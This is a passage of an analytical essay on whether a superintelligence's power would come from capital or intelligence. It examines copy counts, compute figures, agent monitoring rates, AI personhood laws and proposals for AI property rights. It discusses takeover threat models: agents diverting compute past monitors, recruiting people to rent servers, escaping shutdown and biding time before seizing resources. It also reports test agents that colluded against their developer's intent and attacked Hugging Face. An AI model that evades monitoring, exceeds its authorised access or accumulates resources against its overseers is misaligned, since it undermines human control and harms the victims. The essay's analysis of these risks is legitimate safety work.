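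How much this distinction matters depends on whose aims the system serves. If its developer asks it to cure a disease, all the developer's computers and money can help, even though the system owns nothing. If it has aims that its developer opposes, it can count only on the resources in the last column.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

A superintelligence's most valuable starting asset may be copies of itself. In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI systems no more capable than people could still overpower humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. He doesn't think the danger depends on Bostrom's superpowers. He compares this to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

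Karnofsky estimated how many copies a developer could run with the computing power it had used for training. He adapted his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, and they describe a human-level system that arrives around 2036. Training it takes 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second. So the computing power for training could instead run one copy for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

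or about 317 million years. It could equally run about 317 million copies for one year each. That is over 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population.

These are guesses from 2022 about a system nobody had built. If running each copy took ten times as much computing power and training took no more than before, there would be only 32 million copies. Karnofsky also assumes that the developer can still use the computers after training. A company that rented them and spent its whole budget on training couldn't afford to run many copies at first, though investors would probably be quick to fund a system that could do most human work.

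Karnofsky's argument supports the case for capital at least as much as the case for intelligence. He assumes the AI is about as intelligent as a human, and the danger comes from the number of copies, which depends on how many chips they can use. One copy on a rented server would be about as dangerous as one skilled person working from home.

The number of copies may also matter less than the comparison with armies suggests. Copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, so 300 million of them might achieve less than 300 million different people. They would also have to agree on what to do, and copies working for different owners might not.

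Karnofsky expects the first copies to increase their number. They could earn money to rent more hardware, and do research that lets each chip run more copies. There is now some evidence that AI speeds up such research. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers credited much of the increase to AI. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of this. Faster progress on such tasks also doesn't necessarily mean that each chip can run more copies.

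### The calculation with current figures

Karnofsky's calculation depends on how much computing power is available and how much each copy uses. Computing power has grown very quickly. In the November update of Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest site is the one Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware. Colossus 2, which led in September, has about 946, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene has 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

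Epoch AI expects about four-fifths of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The figures also show the power a site can draw, which may be more than it uses. A site can run many jobs at once, so a single AI system wouldn't necessarily have all of the site's power.

To count copies, we need to measure computing power instead of megawatts. Epoch AI measures it in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip, and finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 1 was the largest in September 2024, with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. At that pace, the largest site would now have the equivalent of about 1.3 million. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* puts worldwide sales through 2025 at 20.2 million H100-equivalents.

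An H100 can do at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision calculations per second. With Karnofsky's figure for running a copy, one chip could run 20 copies, and all the world's AI chips could run about 400 million. The world would therefore already have enough chips for the population he imagined for 2036, if human-level systems existed and were as cheap to run as he assumed. (Real programs run well below a chip's maximum speed, so the true number would be lower.)

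If an H100 rented for $3 an hour and ran 20 copies of an AI, each copy would cost 15 cents an hour. Current AI agents seem to cost far more. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives an example in which 800 hours of work by agents took roughly $18,000 of computing, or about $22.50 an hour, which is 150 times as much. The $18,000 may include computing for the agents' experiments as well as for the agents themselves, so ordinary work could cost less than $22.50 an hour.

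Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At $22.50 an hour each, that would have paid for about 92,000 agents working around the clock for those six months.

| Basis | Resources available | Cost of one copy | Number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's estimate from 2022, for about 2036 | 10³⁰ calculations | 10¹⁴ calculations per second | 317 million for a year |
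| All AI chips sold through 2025 | 4 × 10²² calculations per second | 10¹⁴ calculations per second | 400 million at once |
| Largest data centre in November 2026, extrapolated | 2.6 × 10²¹ calculations per second | 10¹⁴ calculations per second | 26 million at once |
| Anthropic's computing bill, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | $22.50 per hour | 92,000 for six months |

The figure in the last row is the most relevant to a system that appeared today, and it is more than 3,000 times lower than Karnofsky's estimate. If the price of an agent's time halved every six months, as Kording and Marinescu report for a given task, the gap could close in about six years, when the same budget would pay for 300 million agents. But developers may use cheaper computing to let each agent think for longer, and then the price of an agent's time would fall more slowly.

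### How many agents run now, and who controls them

Anthropic has also published figures for its own use of agents in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. At $22.50 an hour each, they would cost about $5.9 billion a year.

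Those agents work on tasks for Anthropic. The company says Claude leads 26 per cent of its AI research and development, meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area where Claude works entirely alone.

How much of this computing power an agent could use for its own ends depends on oversight. According to Mint, a monitoring system checks every action on the platform before the agent carries it out. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. Another system looks at the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People see about 50 of those.

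These numbers don't measure how much the monitors miss, since an action that fooled them would not be counted. If agents diverted 1 per cent of their time undetected, they would gain the equivalent of 300 agents working full-time. At $22.50 an hour, that would be worth about $59 million of computing a year, far more than the $1 million stake in the earlier examples.

An AI system could use stolen computing time to write software or plan, but it couldn't pay a laboratory with it. The time would also be hard to keep. Anthropic says its customers want more computing than it can supply, so managers have a strong reason to investigate any that goes missing.

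### The developer's money and customers

The most cash a superintelligence could start with seems to be its developer's bank balance. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, Zvi puts the company's funds at $131 billion, enough to run about 660,000 agents for a year at $22.50 an hour each.

But Anthropic has already promised to spend far more than this. It redacted the total from its public prospectus, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* gives two outside estimates. Reuters reported at least $518 billion over a decade, based on an earlier, confidential version of the filing, and MarketWatch counted up to $807 billion, including spending that may never happen. According to Reuters, Anthropic must pay about 80 per cent of the $518 billion whether or not it uses the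 computers. That is about $414 billion, more than three times its cash. If an AI system took a large part of that cash, the company might struggle to pay for the chips the system runs on.

The system would have no direct claim on the company's money. It could spend whatever budget people gave it, and it might persuade them to increase it, most easily if its advice had already made the company richer. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, so its managers have good reason to keep spending on Claude.

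Customers give the system a much wider reach. Nearly 12,000 organisations now spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and about 250 spend $10 million or more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Many use Claude to write software or handle office work. A superintelligence that replaced Claude could therefore affect thousands of organisations in its first week without owning anything.

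It would have this reach only as long as customers allowed it. Kahn (2026) emphasises in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they can leave at any time. Most of them also wouldn't give it full control of their business.

Goodwill is even harder to count as the system's own, since trust in one model doesn't fully carry over to the next. Zvi reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45 per cent over the third quarter of 2026, after more than doubling in the second, and thinks this was partly because people disliked several of its recent models. A superintelligence would probably please its users more, but exploiting their trust would put all of it at risk, because one customer who discovered the abuse could warn the others.

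### Whether an AI system has to earn its resources

In the theoretical argument that a superintelligence could start small, it can take resources as well as earn them. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems might recruit people to rent servers and buy property for them, or use a company's computers for their own purposes while appearing to work for the company. He thinks a fairly small amount of property where they were safe from shutdown could house a huge population of AI systems.

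He also argues that keeping AI systems few in number might not help. If developers ran human-level AI on only a tiny share of the world's computers, a system that escaped could rent or break into the rest with little competition. A small initial endowment would then be a poor guide to how many copies it could soon run.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks reached outside systems without authorisation, and they needed no capital of their own to do it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had managed to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

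The incident supports Karnofsky's assumption that AI systems would work together. METR found that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Many had the same problem because OpenAI had unintentionally given them tasks that couldn't be completed as intended. Agents with conflicting aims might not have cooperated as well.

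It is much weaker evidence that an AI system could start with nothing. The agents didn't need capital of their own because they were already running on OpenAI's computers at OpenAI's expense. At $22.50 an hour each, 1,200 agents working around the clock would use about $650,000 of computing a day.

The agents' access didn't last, either. The attack wound down after many of their runs ended on 12 July. METR doesn't know why so many stopped at about the same time. An agent that is no longer running can't use anything it has reached. Even while it runs, it doesn't own what it has broken into, and it may be locked out later. To turn access into an endowment, an AI system would have to keep running somewhere its developer couldn't switch it off, and keep control after the victims noticed.

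We can't infer from this incident how hard it would be for an AI to keep resources, because the agents don't seem to have been trying to. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored. A superintelligence that wanted to keep resources might plan for it from the start and hide its actions better.

It might also wait before taking anything. In one of Karnofsky's scenarios, AI systems mostly behave well while people build more computers for them and give them more of the economy to run, because doing so is profitable. Developers are already planning much larger sites. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028, more than twice the capacity of today's largest. But if the system waited for those computers, its developer might replace it with a newer model that had different aims, and the newer model would get them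 instead.

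## How much capital AI systems may be allowed to hold

An AI system that waits for its developer to build larger data centres can use them only if people let it. Governments could limit what AI systems may own or direct, but whether this would work depends partly on how much of a superintelligence's power comes from its capital.

If a superintelligence's impact depends more on its capital than on its intelligence, limiting its capital is a strong form of control. In the earlier production function with σ at 0.5, a system with one unit of capital can never produce more than 2 units of output, however intelligent it becomes. But a limit that works well also gives the system a strong reason to evade it, because with 100 units of intelligence, a second unit of capital would almost double its output.

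If impact depends mainly on intelligence, limits on capital may constrain weaker systems but fail against a superintelligence, which could hide assets, steal them or persuade people to hold them on its behalf. Safety would then depend more on the system's goals. If impact depends mainly on organisation and trust, ownership is the wrong thing to limit, because who lets the system sign contracts and spend budgets would matter more than what it owns.

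### What the law allows now

AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains that American law doesn't recognise AI systems as persons with rights and duties of their own. An AI system therefore can't own a house, a share or a bank balance, though it can direct all of these if the owner lets it.

Companies offer the easiest route to controlling capital. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites a Delaware rule that company directors must be natural persons, so an AI system can't sit on a Delaware company's board. But the directors can follow its advice or let it run the business day to day. In a trust, a human or corporate trustee holds legal title and could take an AI system's advice on investments, though the trustee would still answer to the beneficiaries. Banks have to identify their customers, so an account needs a person or company behind it, but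 the customer can give the system a payment card, as Andon Labs did with Luna. To use a cryptocurrency wallet, an AI system needs only a secret key.

Since 2022, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills against AI personhood or related rights, and four have become law:

- Idaho acted first, in 2022. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) provides that AI "shall not be granted personhood", but leaves the status of existing corporations alone.
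- North Dakota followed in 2023. AI Frontiers counts its law as a ban, but Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, points out that legislators removed the prohibition before passing the bill and left only a general definition of "person".
- Utah's law took effect in 2024. Under the Utah Code (2024), no governmental entity may grant legal personhood to AI or recognise it, and personhood covers the legal rights and obligations of both individuals and other persons.
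- Tennessee changed its definition in April 2026. According to FastDemocracy, "person" in the state's code no longer includes AI, software, computer hardware or any type of machine.

These laws change little for now, because AI systems didn't have such rights before. Their main effect, according to AI Frontiers, is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood later. They also don't settle whether an AI system may run a corporation. Liebman cites Linda Halsey's argument that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because the ban conflicts with the personhood of AI-operated corporations.

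The Ohio General Assembly's proposed *H. B. No. 469* would deny AI systems any legal capacity to own, control or hold title to property, including financial accounts and digital assets. It would also void any appointment of an AI system as a company officer, director or manager. The bill assigns assets that an AI system generates or manages to the person responsible for the system, so a trading program could apparently still manage a billion dollars owned by somebody else.

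Missouri legislators have proposed a similar bar on ownership by AI systems, according to Fox News. Oklahoma's House passed a ban on AI personhood by 94 votes to 2, but BillTrack50's *HB3546* (2026) lists the bill as dead since May 2026. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) challenges Utah's law in court as vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

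All of these measures concern legal status, and none of the four laws limits how much money or computing power an AI system may direct. A regulator who thought capital mattered more than intelligence would want such a limit, because a system's impact depends on the resources it can use, whoever legally owns them.

### Rights as a reason to cooperate

Some writers instead want to let AI systems own property. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that property and contract rights could make cooperation worth more than conflict for both people and AI systems. The table gives illustrative payoffs for a simple version of this argument, with the people's payoff first in each cell.

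| | AI system keeps the peace | AI system attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If people keep the peace, the AI system gets a payoff of 5 by attacking and 3 otherwise. If people attack, it gets 1 by attacking and 0 otherwise. People face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and each get 1, although both would prefer 3.

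Now suppose peace also lets them trade, and trade is worth 1 a year to each side. After three years, lasting peace is worth 6, more than the 5 from a surprise attack. Rights matter because an AI system would have little reason to work for a promised payment if people could legally take it back. Even with rights, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too, so peace also requires each side to trust the other.

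This argument works best when the two sides are about equally strong and need each other. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi explains that Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems to want human labour, for example to maintain data centres. A superintelligence with good robots would gain less from that trade and might gain much more from an attack. If an attack were worth 50 to it instead of 5, it would take 48 years of trade worth 1 a year to make peace the better choice.

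### Assadi's argument from precedent

In *The Case for AI Property Rights* (February 2026), Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, argues that AI systems with their own property would avoid stealing from people because theft would make everyone's property less secure. He doesn't assume that AI systems will need human workers. He would give rights only to AI systems with fairly consistent goals, which he thinks current ones lack. Those with rights could demand wages, make contracts and own land, shares and bonds. He argues that people could live off their own property even if they did no useful work, and he thinks companies would try harder to align AI systems that could demand wages.

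Assadi's main example is Alaska. Its property is worth about $1 trillion, and the other 49 states have enough votes to change the Constitution and take that property. He thinks they don't because people everywhere else would fear being next and would have less reason to work or invest. He also cites Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories, and industrial output fell by 80 per cent. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation can't explain the whole collapse.

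Filan objects that Alaskans resemble other Americans, while people who produce nothing would not resemble AI systems that do all the work, so the AI systems could agree to take property only from those who produce nothing. Assadi answers that weaker AI systems would expect better ones to leave them, like people, with savings but no work to offer, so they would oppose a rule that let others take those savings.

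This reply assumes that AI keeps improving and that older systems can't simply upgrade themselves. Filan thinks AI systems may be much easier to upgrade than people. Assadi asks why people couldn't also be upgraded, perhaps as digital copies of human minds. Upgraded people might keep producing something useful, which would give the AI systems less reason to exclude them.

We can estimate how much fear his argument requires. Suppose people own 10 per cent of the world's assets and AI systems own the rest. Taking everything from people would raise the AI systems' wealth by about 11 per cent. If the precedent gave each of them more than a 10 per cent chance of later losing everything, the theft wouldn't be worth it on average. If people owned only 1 per cent, an extra risk of more than 1 per cent would be enough to make it not worthwhile. So the argument gets stronger as people's share shrinks,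 if the AI systems see the precedent as a real threat.

AI systems might take people's property while respecting one another's. In the nineteenth century, British settlers took nearly all the land of the Aboriginal Tasmanians but respected other settlers' property, apparently without fearing that this would make their own farms less secure. A defender of Assadi could reply that the Tasmanians had never been part of the settlers' markets, whereas people and AI systems would own shares in the same companies. Shared ownership would complicate selective theft, but it wouldn't make it impossible.

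Dwarkesh Patel also argues for giving AI systems a stake in the future. He points out that people initially own nearly everything AI systems need, and he expects systems that leave the human economy to fall behind those that trade within it. He compares people in such an economy to pensioners supported by younger workers. But workers support pensioners partly because they expect to grow old themselves, and AI systems don't expect to become human. Patel's argument therefore depends on something like Assadi's argument, in which AI systems expect to become obsolete. People's bargaining position would also weaken once AI systems could build their own factories.

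### Companies that AI systems run

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose a more limited arrangement, the "A-corp" (algorithmic corporation), which would have human owners but AI managers. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Every official action would need a secure digital certificate, which would let courts trace the action to the company and its owners.

The proposal depends on Arbel and colleagues' "resource constraint thesis". Whatever an AI system wants, it needs resources to get it, and it can't run without computing power. The managers would therefore have a reason to protect the A-corp's assets and to give authority only to AI systems that shared their goals. Careless A-corps would lose their money and disappear. A court could influence the remaining ones with fines, even if their managers cared nothing about the law, because every fine would leave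 less money for the managers' goals.

If capital limits what an AI system can do, anyone who can take that capital away has a way to control the system. This control is weaker if the system can achieve its aims with very little capital, or can steal to replace what it loses.

Deterrence also requires the A-corp to have something to lose. Suppose it could gain $1 million by breaking a law, with a 10 per cent chance of getting caught. A fine would have to exceed $10 million to make the crime unprofitable on average. If the A-corp owned only $2 million, no fine it could pay would be large enough. A very low cap on holdings could therefore make AI systems harder to deter, though a court could also take away their computing power or shut them down.

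### Objections to letting AI systems own property

Property that earns a return can grow until its owner no longer depends on the people who granted the property. In Christiano's model, machines could end up with most of the world's influence this way, and even a small share of the world's wealth could become a majority within decades if it grew much faster than the rest. AI Frontiers acknowledges that legal rights could help an AI system accumulate wealth or political power at everyone else's expense, but adds that a sufficiently powerful system might do so without them.

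Rich owners can also change the rules by paying lobbyists, funding candidates and threatening to move their business elsewhere. If AI systems could vote, copying would make the problem worse, since one company could create a very large number of voters. AI Frontiers prefers narrow bans to a general ban on personhood. The narrow bans could cover, for example, AI voting or AI access to bank accounts and the stock market. But a ban on bank accounts would only help if people didn't open accounts for AI systems, and many would have good business reasons to open them.

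Yudkowsky and Zvi doubt that human property law would bind a superintelligence. Apple obeys American courts partly because the government is much stronger than Apple. A superintelligence stronger than every government could break a contract without fearing the police. On this view, giving it property would do little to keep people safe, since it would respect human ownership only as long as that suited it.

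Assadi argues that respecting human property could suit AI systems for a very long time, because they would need property rules to deal with one another. This argument works only if there are several AI systems and none can defeat the rest. A single dominant superintelligence would have no reason to fear that others would steal from it in turn. Several systems might also agree on new property rules that excluded people, especially if they could inspect one another's code to check that each would keep the agreement. Assadi argues that these alternatives aren't viable, but they remain the greatest weakness in his case. Nobody has observed how AI systems with large holdings of their own would treat human property.

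### Gans's model of a power-seeking AI

The economist Joshua Gans gives a different reason why an AI system might leave other people's property alone in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). He imagines an AI system that only wants to make paperclips, in an economy where anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. Each person has a strength s, from 0 to 1, and owns f(s). The AI system starts with no resources and no strength.

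Strength doesn't come free with intelligence. The AI system has to learn how to take things, and reaching strength y costs c(y). It can then take everything owned by people weaker than y, so it chooses y to maximise

∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y).

Suppose everyone owns the same amount, so f(s) = 1, and strength y costs y². The AI system gains y − y², which is largest at y = 0.5. It then takes half of everything, spends a quarter of the total on becoming strong enough and keeps the other quarter. If strength costs 0.4y² instead, each increase in strength gains more than it costs, so the AI system takes everything. In general, it takes everything if f(s) exceeds the marginal cost of strength at every s.

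Gans also requires the AI system to pay for each step with what it has already taken. Since it starts with nothing, the first step must be free. He suggests it might begin by trading or persuading. In the example with a cost of y², suppose that learning to take anything at all costs an extra 0.05. An AI system with nothing could then never start, but one with an endowment of 0.06 could reach strength 0.1, take 0.1 from the weakest people and use that to continue.

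So far, the model predicts disaster whenever gaining strength takes few enough resources. Gans then changes the result by assuming that an AI system can improve itself only by using other AI systems with specialised goals, and that becoming stronger requires a specialist in gaining power. To become stronger, the paperclip maker would have to switch on a power-seeking system that was stronger than itself and had a different goal. That system would take everything, including the paperclip maker's own resources. The paperclip maker would then get no paperclips, so it would never switch that system on.

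The AI system would still use specialists in research, because they couldn't take its resources by force. For the same reason, the specialists wouldn't switch on a power-seeking system. Gans concludes that such AI systems could obtain resources only through voluntary trade, so people would be no worse off. He adds that a ban on AI ownership might be self-enforcing, because AI systems could gain more from the protection of property rights than from violating them.

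The result depends heavily on the first assumption. Gans accepts that the danger returns if an AI system can improve itself and reliably keep its original goal, because it then faces no risk from a rebellious specialist. The danger would also return if a superintelligence could set the goals of a new system better than people can. Gans doubts that it could, because a specialist unsure whether its job was finished would have a reason to keep gathering power. But a superintelligence might get help from copies of itself that already shared its goal.

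The second assumption looks doubtful for general-purpose AI. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 could already take what didn't belong to them without building a separate specialist. People might also build the power-seeking system themselves, perhaps for war or espionage, and Gans's argument gives them no reason to stop. The model also leaves out alliances, so weaker people in it can't combine to resist.

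Even so, Gans identifies a constraint that arguments for the importance of intelligence often omit. If even a superintelligence finds it hard to control more capable successors, its own caution would slow its accumulation of capital more than a legal limit might.

### Three kinds of limit

A government could restrict AI holdings by limiting how much a system receives at the start, how much it may hold in total or how fast its holdings may grow. The table compares these limits for a system with $1 million at the two growth rates used earlier, fourteenfold and 10 per cent a year. The figures assume that the system obeys the limits and do not account for market capacity.

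| Rule | Fourteenfold growth, after 5 years | 10 per cent growth, after 5 years | 10 per cent growth, after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $538 billion | $1.6 million | $117 million |
| Starting grant of at most $100,000 | $54 billion | $0.16 million | $12 million |
| Total holdings of at most $10 million | $10 million | $1.6 million | $10 million |
| Growth of at most 10 per cent a year | $1.6 million | $1.6 million | $117 million |

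A cap on the starting grant is the weakest limit on a capable system. At fourteenfold growth, the system would make up for the smaller grant in less than a year. The cap would work much better if the system faced an unavoidable early expense, as in the modified version of Gans's example. The cap is also hard to define, because a superintelligence would already run on its developer's computers and might manage its customers' money.

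A cap on total holdings limits an AI system's capital however fast it grows, and it makes most sense if impact depends more on capital than on intelligence. But a system could evade the cap by dividing its assets among many companies. A thousand copies that each held $10 million would together control $10 billion. To prevent this, regulators would have to know which AI systems were working together, and Arbel and colleagues argue that even telling one AI agent from another is unusually hard.

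A limit on how fast an AI system's capital may grow affects only systems whose capital grows quickly, so it would be useful if intelligence can turn small stakes into large ones. It would also give people time to notice that a system was becoming rich. If the limit equalled the growth rate of the whole economy, no single system could increase its share of the world's wealth, though AI systems' combined share could still rise as people created more of them. Such a limit would also make starting wealth decisive among AI systems, because a more skilful system could no longer catch up with a richer one.

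A growth limit could work alongside a cap on total assets, but both would have to cover the assets a system directs as well as those it owns. Under Ohio's proposed rule, an AI system's legal holdings would always be zero, even if it ran a large company. Computing power may be easier to limit than money, because large data centres are hard to hide and a system can't run without chips. A limit on computing would also restrict how many copies of a system could work at once. But it would do little about a system that needed only a few copies and had persuaded somebody else to spend the money.
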